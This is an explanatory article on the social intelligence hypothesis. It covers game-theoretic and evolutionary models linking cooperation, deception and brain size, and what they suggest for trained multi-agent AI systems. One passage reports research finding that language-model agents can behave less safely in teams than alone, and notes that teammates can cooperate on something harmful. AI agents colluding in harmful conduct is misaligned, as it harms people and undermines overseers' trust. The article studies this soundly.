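# What evolutionary studies of cooperation and brain size imply for trained AI agents

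## What is the social intelligence hypothesis, and why ask it of trained agents?

The social intelligence hypothesis is the claim that the demands of social life selected for advanced cognition. Biologists and psychologists developed it mainly to explain why monkeys, apes and humans have unusually large brains and seem more intelligent than gathering fruit and leaves requires. A version called the social brain hypothesis relates brain size to group life, proposing that animals need larger brains to maintain more relationships. Artificial intelligence researchers have since taken up the idea. They train groups of agents together and want to know whether interacting with others makes an agent more capable, and what would make such agents cooperate.

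### What a brain costs

The adult human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses about 20 per cent of the energy a person takes in (Dunbar, *The Social Brain Hypothesis*, 1998). At the age in childhood when neurons form connections fastest, it uses over 60 per cent of the body's resting metabolism (*From fossils to mind*, 2023). The brain is 2 to 3 per cent of body mass in mice, monkeys and humans alike, yet it uses only 8 per cent of the energy in mice and 13 per cent in monkeys (*From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism*, 2022). The body keeps supplying the brain with energy even during starvation, and interrupting that supply generally does lasting harm to the brain's development and performance (*Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, 2023).

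Selection should remove an organ that uses this much energy unless it brings enough benefit in return. Dunbar used this point against explanations that show only how a species could supply a large brain with energy, for instance by having a big body or a rich diet. Even if a species could supply that energy, a lineage that grew a large brain for no benefit would lose out to one that used less. So large brains must have improved survival or reproduction enough to make up for the energy they used.

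In ecological explanations, big brains evolved because they help animals find and extract food, whether by remembering where scattered fruit ripens, keeping a map of a large range, or getting at food inside shells and termite mounds. In cultural explanations, they evolved because they let animals learn useful skills from one another.

### From lemurs to the social brain

Until the 1980s, most researchers took some form of the ecological answer for granted and treated complex societies as a by-product of technical intelligence. *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (Byrne, 2018) describes the few dissenters. In 1953, after studying the manoeuvres of male baboons, Michael Chance and Allan Mead suggested that social challenges might select for intelligence. Alison Jolly went further in 1966, proposing that social living led to intelligence rather than the reverse. The lemurs she studied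 were highly social but seemed technically inept, which would be odd if complex societies were a by-product of technical intelligence.

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey reached a similar view separately and credited Jolly in a postscript. *The social function of intellect* (Humphrey, 1976) starts from the observation that apes reason impressively in the laboratory but seem to have little need to in the wild. The gorillas that Humphrey watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plentiful food, few predators and little to do except eat, sleep and play. Even chimpanzees fishing for termites seemed to rely on trial and error and on imitation. Humphrey therefore asked where apes use creative reasoning if they do not need it to get food.

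Humphrey's answer was that apes use their intelligence on each other. Young apes learn practical skills in a community that protects them for years and keeps experienced elders around. The community also includes dependents, relatives and rivals who quarrel over food and mates. Each member gains from keeping the group intact, but also from exploiting others in it. Planning in such a group is like chess, because the value of a move depends on the reply. Humphrey concluded that the main job of creative intellect was "to hold society together".

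An animal's social opponents belong to its own breeding population. If outwitting them brings more offspring, the heritable traits that helped will spread, and the next generation will face cleverer opponents. Humphrey called this a ratchet, and expected it to stop only when social argument took up more time than the animals could spare. Foraging does not escalate in this way, at least not on that timescale, because fruit trees do not become harder to exploit when monkeys become smarter.

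Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected these early papers in a 1988 book, *Machiavellian Intelligence*, whose title became a name for the hypothesis. Byrne maintains that the name covers friendship, reconciliation, support for kin and returned favours just as much as deceit, and Machiavelli did advise the prince to be generous for as long as it benefited him. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, instead treat tactical deception as the defining feature. They object that a theory of mutual exploitation cannot explain why the exploited stay in the group. This objection works against the narrow reading but is much weaker against Byrne's.

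Dunbar made the idea measurable. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), Dunbar compared species and found that the relative size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that accounts for most of a primate's brain volume, correlated with group size but not with ecological variables. Dunbar proposed that the number of neurons limits how many relationships an animal can monitor at once. Biologists still dispute the correlation, and *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) rejects the social explanation for octopuses, squid and their relatives.

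So "social life" can mean at least four different pressures. One is the pressure to outwit rivals, which drives Humphrey's ratchet.

A second is managing bonds. Dunbar and Shultz argue that primates solve an ecological problem, chiefly predation, by living in cohesive groups, and that they need large brains to keep those groups together. Herds of hoofed animals drift apart because some members want to feed while others want to rest. To stay with its group, a monkey has to resist the urge to keep eating when the others move off. In birds, the bond is usually between a breeding pair. *Pair-bond strength is consistent and related to partner responsiveness* (Hahn, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) calls the social intelligence hypothesis "highly influential but controversial" and raises the possibility that a lasting bond might reduce the need for thinking, because a familiar partner is predictable.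 In the wild jackdaws studied, males with stronger bonds responded more to a mate's distress, which counts against that possibility, but strongly bonded pairs raised no more chicks.

The third pressure is cooperation itself. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015) describes a version of the hypothesis in which hunting together or fighting a neighbouring group rewards individuals who can form shared goals and coordinate quickly.

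The fourth variant is learning from others, where the social and cultural explanations overlap. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (2021) treats it as a direct competitor to the strategic version, although both are forms of the social brain hypothesis. These distinctions matter when applying the idea to machines because the variants call for different training. An agent would need opponents under the first, teammates under the second and third, and someone worth copying under the fourth.

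### A game in which defection wins

Cooperation needs explaining for a separate reason, which has nothing to do with brain tissue. A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. The simplest case for two players is the donation game. A player who cooperates pays a cost c and gives the partner a benefit b, with b larger than c; a player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 5 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, the first player's first:

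| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 4 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, because the player keeps the 1 that cooperating would take away, so the first player doesn't need to guess what the second will do. The same is true for the second player, so both defect and get 0, when they could have had 4 each by cooperating.

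Biologists use the same structure. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) simulated a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 1, each 2 higher than in the table. If the players meet only once, neither cooperates at equilibrium. In larger groups the problem is free-riding. As Gavrilets describes it, when members share the benefits of a hunt or a defence regardless of effort, each does best to leave the effort to the others, and if enough of them do so, there are no benefits to share.

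Animals do cooperate, and several mechanisms can sustain cooperation as they evolve. Direct reciprocity works because the same parties meet again, and indirect reciprocity works because others learn how an agent has behaved and respond to its reputation. Kinship works through relatedness, written r, which measures how much more likely a partner is than an average member of the population to carry the actor's genes. Competition between groups can also favour groups whose members contribute. Both kinds of reciprocity rely on contingent strategies, which are rules that make an agent's cooperation depend on what others have done. The puzzle about cooperation is connected to the one about brains because these strategies need some memory and processing, while "always defect" needs neither.

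### How an agent learns

A trained agent's behaviour changes through training, not reproduction. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Designers also specify a reward, a number that scores how well the agent has done. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, a program computes the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high reward become more probable. A policy gradient method does this by estimating, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower expected reward, then moving all the parameters a little in the direction that raises it. Each such move is called a gradient update, and training consists of a great many of them.

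The donation game is small enough to show this by hand. Take a policy with a single adjustable number, p, the probability of cooperating, and let q be the probability that the partner cooperates. The agent's expected reward is

5q − p.

The partner's contribution, 5q, does not depend on p, so raising p by 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.1 whatever the partner does. The gradient is −1 everywhere, and each update lowers p until the agent almost never cooperates. Gradient training therefore produces the same result as selection does for a single meeting, though it is harder to say how closely the two processes resemble each other in general.

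If each agent's reward is instead the sum of their two rewards, each receives 4p + 4q. The gradient with respect to p becomes +4, and the same method applied to the same policy produces an agent that nearly always cooperates. The agent cooperates because the designer changed its reward, not because it became cleverer, and natural selection offers no way to make that change.

When rewards arrive over time, the discount factor, gamma, sets how much a learning agent values a reward one step later. It lies between 0 and 1. With gamma at 0.9, a reward of 5 in the next round counts as 4.5 now, and a reward of 5 ten rounds away counts as about 1.7. With gamma at 0, only the present round counts, so it makes no difference to the agent whether it will meet a partner once or a thousand times.

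Multi-agent reinforcement learning means training several agents by reward in a shared environment. This adds a difficulty because each agent's partners are learning too, so a policy that worked earlier may fail once they change. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) is a current example, and it opens with the idea that human brains evolved for life in groups. The researchers trained teams of four copies of a small language model that all used the same weights, which is called parameter sharing. In one task, each agent received a private number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted the complete sorted list, which required messages from all the others. For each problem, they ran eight separate teams and compared each team's reward with the average of the eight. The update then made the text written by better-than-average teams more probable and the text written by worse ones less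 so.

Jha and colleagues gave every member of a team the same reward. They report that rewarding each agent for its own success instead created a social dilemma that undermined cooperation. The dilemma arose because the reward included a penalty for the text an agent generated. As with giving food in the donation game, sending a message slightly reduced the sender's own reward while helping whoever read it.

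### Capability and cooperation

There are two questions to ask of such agents. Does social pressure produce capability? And which conditions make agents cooperate?

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that more powerful AI will come from societies of interacting agents rather than one colossal mind. It bases this partly on the claim that primate intelligence scaled with social group size and not with the difficulty of the habitat. The biology is much less settled than that. Byrne, who helped to name the social intelligence hypothesis, no longer thinks it could be a complete explanation, partly because great apes outdo monkeys at technical tasks and at reading other minds without living in larger groups. The paper's conclusion about AI might still be right, but the primate evidence is not enough to establish it.

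Trained agents are also worth studying because they allow controlled experiments. Dunbar and Shultz concede that virtually all the evidence on brain evolution is correlational, since nobody can rerun primate evolution with smaller groups. An engineer can train the same network alone, against rivals, or in a team, and compare the results. Humphrey partly anticipated this in 1976, when he suggested that the partner in a laboratory test of social skill could be a computer-controlled "social robot". A positive result in machines would show that social pressure can produce capability, but not that it did so in monkeys.

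It also wouldn't show whether the resulting agents cooperate. Humphrey's ratchet depends on individuals outwitting others, so an agent that became capable that way might be better at exploiting its partners. The policy with one adjustable number has almost no intelligence, yet it cooperated reliably once the reward was shared. In prisoner's dilemma simulations by McNally and colleagues, populations with larger neural networks cooperated less on average, although they also reached higher peaks of cooperation.

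Work on current AI systems points the same way. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and Matthews (2026) compared how safely language-model agents behave alone and in teams, and found that the gap showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another. These results don't support the idea that good conduct in groups comes automatically with capability. However, safe behaviour in a team is not the same as cooperation in a social dilemma, since teammates can cooperate on something harmful.

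## How could cooperation select for intelligence?

Remembering how a partner behaved takes more brain than always defecting, which takes almost none. If animals can get the benefits of cooperation only by keeping track of their partners, selection might favour a better brain despite the energy it uses. But the benefits could be too small to make up for that energy, or a population could contain so little cooperation that a good memory is useless. McNally and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation where brains could grow or shrink. They set a penalty for a bigger brain but let its benefits emerge from the games.

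### Fifty networks, two games

Each population consisted of 50 small neural networks that played a repeated game. After every round, each network's cognitive nodes received two numbers, the network's own payoff and its opponent's. Each node multiplied the numbers by its own weights, added the results and converted the total to a value between 0 and 1. An output node then combined these values into a probability of cooperating in the next round. A cognitive node could also have a memory node (the paper calls it a context node), which stored the cognitive node's latest value and fed it back one round later. Because each stored value depended partly on the one before, a memory node could summarize the game so far without storing a list of moves.

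A network could have up to 10 cognitive nodes and 10 memory nodes. A network with neither kind kept repeating its inherited first move, so it always cooperated or always defected.

More complicated strategies need more nodes. A network can play a rough version of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move, with one cognitive node. In the prisoner's dilemma that McNally and colleagues used, a player receives 6 or 7 if the partner cooperated and 1 or 2 if the partner defected, so the node only has to detect whether the player's own payoff was high. Win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move after a high payoff and switches after a low one, needs at least two cognitive nodes if the network has no memory nodes. This strategy cooperates if both players received 6 or both received 2 in the last round, and defects if one received 7 and the other 1. One node can't separate these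 cases because no weighted sum of the two payoffs does so with a single cut-off.

In every generation, each network played all 49 others. Its fitness was its mean payoff per round minus a charge for each node. Networks then reproduced asexually, with a probability proportional to their fitness. Mutation altered the offspring's weights and sometimes added or removed a node, and the parents died. The researchers ran this for 50,000 generations, 10 times for each of two games, which makes 50 million networks in total. The payoffs to a single player were:

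| | Both cooperate | Both defect | Defects against a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Snowdrift game | 5 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma here is the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, with 2 added to every payoff, so mutual cooperation gives 4 + 2 = 6 and exploiting a cooperator gives 5 + 2 = 7. Adding 2 doesn't change the incentives, but it weakens selection slightly because reproduction is proportional to fitness and the ratio of 7 to 6 is smaller than that of 5 to 4.

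In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift, and either can dig. The payoffs fit a game in which a cleared road is worth 7 points to each driver, clearing it alone takes away 6, and 1 point is added to every payoff. If both dig, they share the work and get 7 − 3 + 1 = 5 each. If only one digs, the digger gets 7 − 6 + 1 = 2 and the other driver gets 7 + 1 = 8. If neither digs, each gets 1. A driver therefore does better by defecting if the other digs, but by digging if the other doesn't.

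Some players therefore cooperate in the snowdrift game even if they meet only once. Let q be the share of the population that cooperates. A cooperator's expected payoff is 5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q, and a defector's is 8q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 7q. These are equal at q = 0.25. Cooperators do better below that share and defectors do better above it, so the population settles with one cooperator in four. The average payoff is then 2.75, although everyone would get 5 if they all cooperated.

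McNally and colleagues give the one-shot cooperation rate in their simulations as 0.23, not 0.25, probably because the population has only 50 players and nobody plays against themselves. With k cooperators, each cooperator meets k − 1 other cooperators and 50 − k defectors, for a total payoff of 3k + 95. Each defector meets k cooperators and 49 − k other defectors, for a total payoff of 7k + 49. The two payoffs are equal at k = 11.5, which is 23 per cent of 50.

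### When extra nodes paid

To find out when selection favoured intelligence, the researchers calculated the covariance between fitness and node count in each generation. It is positive if networks with more nodes tend to be fitter. Suppose half of a population has no nodes and a fitness of 3, while the other half has two nodes and a fitness of 4. The average node count is 1 and the average fitness is 3.5. Each network is either above both averages or below both, by 1 node and 0.5 units of fitness, so the covariance is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The networks with two nodes leave four offspring for every three left by the others, so the average node count rises from 1 to about 1.14 before mutation.

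This measures the pressure on brain size at a given moment, not the size that eventually evolves. It also doesn't prove that the nodes caused the higher fitness, because in an asexual population a useless node can spread for a while alongside a good set of weights. But such accidents should mostly cancel out over half a million generations for each game.

Selection for intelligence was strongest while cooperation was rising from the level expected in a one-shot game, which is zero in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs explain this. If everybody always defects, everybody gets 2 a round, and nodes reduce a network's fitness without bringing any benefit. Once a few partners return cooperation, two networks that play something like tit-for-tat can get 6 a round from each other, while a network that always defects gets 7 from such a partner once and then about 2 a round. The benefit of the nodes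 then outweighs their fitness penalty because they let a network direct cooperation towards those who return it, which biologists call assortment.

This advantage disappears if cooperation becomes very common. Among cooperators, a network that cooperates unconditionally also gets a payoff of 6, and it needs no nodes, so it avoids the penalty for having them. Such networks spread, but they are easy to exploit, so defectors then spread and cooperation falls again. The simulated populations repeated this cycle many times.

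In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence peaked when the cooperation rate was just above the one-shot rate of 0.23. Nodes could sometimes be an advantage in this game even while cooperation was falling, because there was still enough cooperation to exploit and some of the networks causing the fall were intelligent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the networks that drove cooperation towards zero always defected, which requires no nodes.

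### The arms race

Once contingent strategies are common, a network can also gain by outwitting them. Some networks in the simulation cooperated at first and then switched to defection. Others responded to one defection with two of their own. Many of those that resembled win-stay, lose-shift also switched to permanent defection against an opponent that nearly always defected. A network with more memory could identify what kind of opponent it faced, so opponents could gain by disguising their strategies. The best response to the population could therefore change from one generation to the next. McNally and colleagues call this a Machiavellian arms race.

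They sorted the networks into four types by how each behaved against a fixed set of test opponents, then tested whether selection for intelligence rose with the share of contingent types. In the snowdrift game it did, with correlations of 0.20 for networks resembling tit-for-tat and 0.24 for those resembling win-stay, lose-shift. In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding correlations were 0.55 and 0.32 when at least half of all moves were cooperative, but slightly negative, at −0.09 and −0.05, when fewer than half were.

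So a different group must have started the selection for intelligence in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers attribute it to "mean" contingent strategies, which responded to their partners but defected so often that the sorting grouped them with networks that always defect. These strategies selected for intelligence while cooperation was rare, and kinder strategies did so as cooperation spread.

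The race resembled Humphrey's ratchet but was less steady. Cooperation repeatedly collapsed in these simulations, which removed the conditions in which nodes were most beneficial.

### Larger networks, wider swings

Cooperation may select for intelligence, but in the prisoner's dilemma intelligence was associated with slightly less cooperation. The rank correlation between average node count and cooperation was about −0.23, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in rank. In the snowdrift game the correlation was 0.009, which is statistically significant because the simulation covers so many generations, but far too small to matter.

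Network size had a clearer effect on the range of cooperation. In both games, cooperation varied more and reached a higher maximum when the networks were larger. Networks with more nodes were better at finding cooperative partners, so cooperation could build on itself and reach levels that it didn't in simple networks. But high levels of cooperation also brought in unconditional cooperators and the networks that exploited them. A network could use the same nodes to find cooperative partners or to exploit others.

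A modeller can get a more cooperative result by specifying what the intelligence is for. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that infers what others want and believe, and cooperates with those it judges to be like itself. Cooperation emerged when they put this agent into evolutionary simulations. McNally and colleagues didn't specify a purpose, so their networks could just as well evolve to cheat.

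### An arms race without cooperation

Competition for mates can also make brains grow in a model. In *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, Gavrilets and Vose (2006) simulated males who compete for mates using strategies they invent or learn from others. Genes control how easily a male learns a strategy and how many strategies his brain can hold. Increasing either trait lowers his chance of surviving to adulthood. The outcome of a contest depends on the difference between the two males' strategies, so a strategy they both know gives neither an advantage.

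The simulations began with both traits at zero, in populations of between 50 and 150, and little changed for thousands of generations. A male benefits only if he can learn strategies, has room to store them, and has someone to learn from. With parameter values that Gavrilets and Vose consider realistic, it took roughly 5,000 to 25,000 generations for mutation and chance to produce this combination. Both traits then increased rapidly in what they call a cognitive explosion, reaching substantial levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations. At 20 to 25 years a generation, even the longer of these periods lasts less than a million years.

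Stronger sexual competition increased the capacity that evolved, though not hugely. In one set of runs, where brains could hold at most 64 strategies, average capacity evolved to 57 when a male who won every contest gained access to the equivalent of 20 females. When he gained access to only 5, it evolved to 47.5. By the model's survival formula, an animal with the average capacity and learning ability from the high-competition runs was about 11 per cent less likely to reach adulthood than one with neither. Gavrilets and Vose say that the costs of a large brain end the explosion. That seems right for learning ability, which settled at a middling level, but capacity typically climbed until it approached the maximum the model allowed.

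Nobody in this model cooperates. The males' larger brains mainly help them keep up with one another, as in an ordinary arms race. These brains lower survival and bring no benefit to the population as a whole. The strategies don't become more sophisticated either, because complex ones give a male a bigger advantage but simple ones are easier to learn and replace them. Learning from others matters so much here that *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) suggests interpreting the model as one of culture.

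The simulation by McNally and colleagues therefore shows that cooperation can select for intelligence, but not that selection for intelligence requires it. In their model, this selection starts only if the networks already have some cooperation, while in Gavrilets and Vose's it starts only if males have rivals worth copying.

### Cooperation as something to exploit

Cheats live off cooperators, so cheating and cooperation are harder to separate than this contrast suggests. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) modelled three strategies. Conditional cooperators try to cooperate only with other cooperators, honest defectors always defect openly, and tactical deceivers always defect but give up some of their payoff to hide it.

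Suppose that in a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, hiding a defection lowers the deceiver's payoff by 0.5, and conditional cooperators mistakenly cooperate with honest defectors 20 per cent of the time. If deception works with probability q, they cooperate with a deceiver with probability 0.2 + 0.8q. In a population of conditional cooperators everyone earns 4, and a lone deceiver earns 5(0.2 + 0.8q) − 0.5, which is more than 4 if q is above 0.875.

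Above that threshold, deceivers replace the conditional cooperators, and cooperation ends. But once there is nobody left to deceive, hiding a defection wastes 0.5, so honest defectors replace the deceivers. Below the threshold, deceivers can't become established. Deception doesn't last in either case, so there would be no lasting selection for the abilities behind it.

Cooperation can last if deception works less well as it becomes more common, for instance because cooperators learn to spot it. McNally and Jackson represented this by setting q equal to 1 minus the share of deceivers. With the same numbers as before, the population settles at about 86 per cent conditional cooperators and 14 per cent deceivers. Both earn about 3.3 a round, which is less than the 4 that everyone would get without deception but well above zero. An honest defector would earn only about 0.9, so it can't invade.

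McNally and Jackson reasoned that a species that cooperates in more ways gives deceivers more to exploit, and tested this with data on 24 primate species. They counted how many of three cooperative behaviours each species shows: forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. Species with more of these behaviours had more reports of deception, even after controlling for neocortex size and how much each species had been studied. Dunbar and Shultz note that the frequency of deception also correlates with relative neocortex size, but in McNally and Jackson's analysis neocortex size had no significant effect once cooperation was included.

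This evidence is suggestive but weak. The reports of deception are almost all anecdotes, and the cooperation score only records whether a behaviour is present. More importantly for the argument about brains, the model's three strategies are fixed, and better brains don't evolve in it. Deception selects for intelligence only if it is mentally demanding, and McNally and Jackson themselves point out that an animal can mislead another without any beliefs about what the other will think.

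Detection seems to matter for cooperation more generally. In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) let individuals spread false information about others. Reputations became inconsistent, and cooperation collapsed.

### Working together in groups

The cooperation described so far has been between pairs, but hunting and fighting often involve whole groups. Gavrilets modelled groups whose members could evolve both the effort they contribute and their collaborative ability (α), which determines how well their efforts combine. If n members each contribute an effort x, the group achieves x times n to the power α. For eight members who each contribute 1, the total is 8 when α is 1, about 2.8 when α is 0.5, and about 22.6 when α is 1.5. When α is very low, the group achieves only as much as its hardest-working member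 could alone.

Collaborative ability evolved very differently depending on what the groups were doing. In "us versus nature" games, such as hunting or defence against predators, a group succeeds if its combined effort is large enough. Selection favours better collaboration only if members are already making a substantial effort. At first they aren't, because each member gains by leaving the work to others, so neither effort nor ability increased in most of the simulations.

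In "us versus them" games, groups compete for a fixed total of resources, so a group's share depends on how it performs relative to its neighbours. If they all do almost nothing, a group that does slightly more wins a much larger share. Effort therefore always evolves, and collaborative ability usually follows unless it reduces fitness too much. For groups of n, Gavrilets's approximation puts the limit at a loss of ln(n)/(n − 1) of an individual's fitness for each unit of α. This is about 46 per cent for groups of four, 30 for groups of eight and 23 for groups of twelve. The simulations fit this well. In groups of eight, high ability evolved when the loss was 20 per cent but not when it was 40 per cent.

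So larger groups make collaborative ability harder to evolve. How well a group collaborates depends on its members' average ability, and one member's improvement raises that average less in a larger group, while the disadvantage to that member stays the same. This is the reverse of what the social brain hypothesis might lead a reader to expect, because the individuals in this model don't have relationships to keep track of.

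When ability stayed low, each group ended up with about one member who did the work while the rest did nothing. Gavrilets compares this with chimpanzee hunting, in which a few "impact hunters" provide most of the effort. Gavrilets concludes that our ancestors probably learned to collaborate by fighting other groups and only later applied the skill to hunting, although others have proposed the opposite order. On this account, competition between groups explains cooperation within them. If every group collaborated twice as well, the average group would win no more conflicts than before, because each conflict would still have a loser.

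### Starting with kin

dos Santos and West (2018), in *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans*, propose that family came first. Early humans probably lived in small groups of relatives, where cooperation could evolve because the benefits went to kin. Intelligence then made cooperation more productive, and eventually it paid well enough to survive among strangers.

In their model, a cooperator pays c to produce a benefit b that the whole group of n shares equally, including the cooperator. An individual can also pay d for better cognition, which adds an amount to the benefit it produces. Suppose n is 10, b is 5 and c is 1. A contributor gets back only 0.5 of the benefit, so contributing is a loss of 0.5. Relatives' shares count too, in proportion to relatedness r, so cooperation evolves if

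(1 + 9r) × 0.5 > 1,

which means r above about 0.11. Let r be 0.2, so that cooperation spreads, and let cognition cost 0.5 and add 6 to the benefit. The extra 6 is worth 0.6 to the individual who produces it, even before counting relatives, so cognition spreads as well. Each contribution now yields 11, of which the contributor gets 1.1. If relatedness then falls to zero, contributing still pays, because 1.1 is more than 1.

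The researchers confirmed this in simulations of a million generations, cutting relatedness to 0.01 halfway through. Cooperation survived if cognition had made it productive enough and otherwise collapsed. It was more robust with synergy, meaning that intelligent cooperators achieve more together than the sum of what each adds. But synergy alone couldn't make intelligence begin to evolve in the model, because the first intelligent individual has no intelligent partners.

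Cooperation survives here because intelligence raises the return on contributing until contributors get back at least as much as they put in, so the situation is no longer a social dilemma. Intelligence hasn't made anyone more willing to sacrifice for others. The result depends on what the intelligence can do and on group size. In a group of 12, the contributor's share of 11 would be about 0.92, and cooperation among strangers would fail.

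dos Santos and West also considered a nastier kind of cognition, which lets clever individuals take more than their share. It evolves more easily. It can spread without any relatedness as long as others cooperate, and it can persist even if it adds nothing to what the group produces, because anyone who gives it up becomes a victim. High relatedness works against this purely exploitative kind, since the victims are then relatives.

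The models disagree about kinship more broadly. In dos Santos and West's model, kinship starts the evolution of intelligence, whereas McNally and colleagues suspect that high relatedness would hinder it by making unconditional cooperation good enough. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (2018) gives that suspicion some support. Its agents could either follow an intuitive rule or give up some of their payoff to work out whether they were in a one-shot or a repeated game. Population structure, in which individuals deal mostly with their neighbours, favoured cooperating without thinking. The models may disagree because intelligence makes help more valuable in dos Santos and West's, whereas in McNally and colleagues' it helps individuals choose whom to help, which becomes redundant when everyone cooperates anyway.

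### From models to real brains

"Intelligence" means node count in one of these models, room for learned strategies in another, and the ability to combine efforts in a third. McNally and colleagues chose node count because comparative studies use brain size similarly. They acknowledge that it measures the potential for complex behaviour, not whether the behaviour is wise, so a large network with badly chosen weights would score as highly intelligent. Their nodes were also useful only in the game, so the simulation could not have shown that foraging or toolmaking was more important.

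The task was also narrow, since each population evolved in a single game with fixed payoffs. Each network received its opponent's exact payoff after every round, and animals rarely have such good information. The networks also never had to tell individuals apart or keep track of several relationships, the demands that Dunbar's version of the hypothesis emphasises. McNally and colleagues suggest that playing several games at once could greatly increase the complexity of strategies. That is plausible and might strengthen selection for intelligence, but a brain that is good at one game might be poor at another.

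A bigger problem is that models with very different assumptions all produce intelligence. Brains or abilities grow because of reciprocity in one model, competition for mates in another, and conflict between groups or help among kin in the others. At most one of these can have been the main cause in any given lineage, so a model that produces intelligence is poor evidence that evolution took that route. Gavrilets and Vose say explicitly that they aimed to test whether their explanation is plausible, not to prove that evolution happened that way. Their model isn't meant to explain why only the human lineage had a cognitive explosion.

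Biologists could choose between the routes by testing predictions on which the models differ, and dos Santos and West offer some. If intelligence made cooperation a net benefit to the cooperator, primates should manage mentally demanding cooperative tasks with less closely related partners, and without policing one another. Human hunters should also show synergy, with a party of ten specialists succeeding more than twice as often as a party of five. That comparison needs care, because hunters in a small party may be more spread out, with more chances to slack off unseen.

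## Do social species have larger brains?

Evolutionary models can show that social life might favour larger brains. To test whether it did, biologists mostly compare living species. If social demands drove brain growth, species with more demanding social lives should have larger brains after researchers account for other influences. Primates often seem to fit this prediction, but the result depends on how researchers measure brains and social life, and on which species they include.

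### How a comparative test works

Primate brains weigh under 2 grams in mouse lemurs, up to 450 grams in chimpanzees and 1,300 to 1,400 grams in humans, according to DeCasien (2017), in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. Much of this variation reflects body size, so many studies use relative brain size, which is brain size compared with the size expected for a species' body size. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, estimated that primate brain volume rises with body mass to the power of 0.56. A species ten times as heavy as another should have a brain about 3.6 times as large. A brain 4.5 times as large would be about 24 per cent above the prediction.

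Other studies use absolute brain size or the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The usual measure of social life is average group size, because fieldworkers have recorded it for many species.

Researchers also have to allow for shared ancestry. Suppose an ancestor with a large brain and large groups gave rise to ten species that inherited both traits. They would add ten points to a graph, but the two traits might have changed together only once. A typical analysis therefore fits an equation such as

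log(brain) = a + b × log(body) + c × log(group size) + d × (leaf-eater or not) + error,

and assumes that close relatives have similar errors. Ten similar relatives then count for little more than one. The number c shows how brain size varies with group size among species with the same body size and diet.

### Groups or fruit?

In 1992, Dunbar found that neocortex ratio correlated with group size across 38 genera of primates. He found no such relationship with ecological variables such as the percentage of fruit in the diet. For the next two decades, the social brain hypothesis was the leading explanation for large primate brains.

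DeCasien began to doubt the social brain hypothesis after noticing that two studies of mating systems contradicted each other. One found the largest relative brains in monogamous species, and the other found them in species where several males and several females mate with one another. Both results were presented as support for the hypothesis, because either a lasting bond or many partners can seem more demanding. Since the hypothesis can fit both results, it predicts very little about mating systems.

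DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham then compared more than 140 primate species, whereas most earlier studies had used fewer than 50. They left out humans because our brains are exceptionally large. In *Food for thought*, a summary of the 2017 study in TheScienceBreaker, they report that species eating fruit or small animals had larger brains for their body size than species eating leaves. Neither group size nor mating system explained the differences.

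Fruit could matter because it provides more energy than leaves, which helps an animal support a large brain, and because it is harder to find. Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big* describes a 1981 comparison by the anthropologist Katherine Milton. Fruit-eating spider monkeys searched for food in an area more than 25 times as large as that of leaf-eating howler monkeys, and had brains more than twice as large.

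Dunbar repeated the objection that a rich diet makes a large brain possible without making it useful, and argued that DeCasien and colleagues had therefore treated a constraint as a cause. Dunbar also argued that they should have measured the neocortex instead of the whole brain. DeCasien agrees that energy alone can't explain why a large brain would be an advantage, so the difficulty of finding fruit is important to the argument. Comparing species can't show whether the energy in fruit or the difficulty of finding it produced the correlation.

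### One set of brains, two sets of field data

Powell, Isler and Barton, in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* (2017), examined whether such results would hold with a different dataset. They used two compilations of primate behaviour, one by Isler and an older one by Charles Nunn and Carel van Schaik, each covering roughly a hundred species, and took brain volumes for both from the same source. They tested five features: group size, home range size, diet, whether a species is active by day or night, and whether it lives on the ground or in trees.

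The features that predicted brain size, after accounting for body size and ancestry, were as follows:

| Species included | Isler's data | Nunn and van Schaik's data |
|---|---|---|
| All available | Home range, active by day | Home range |
| The same species in both | Diet | Home range |
| Different species in each | Diet | None |
| Only those in Stephan's brain data | Group size, diet | Group size, diet |

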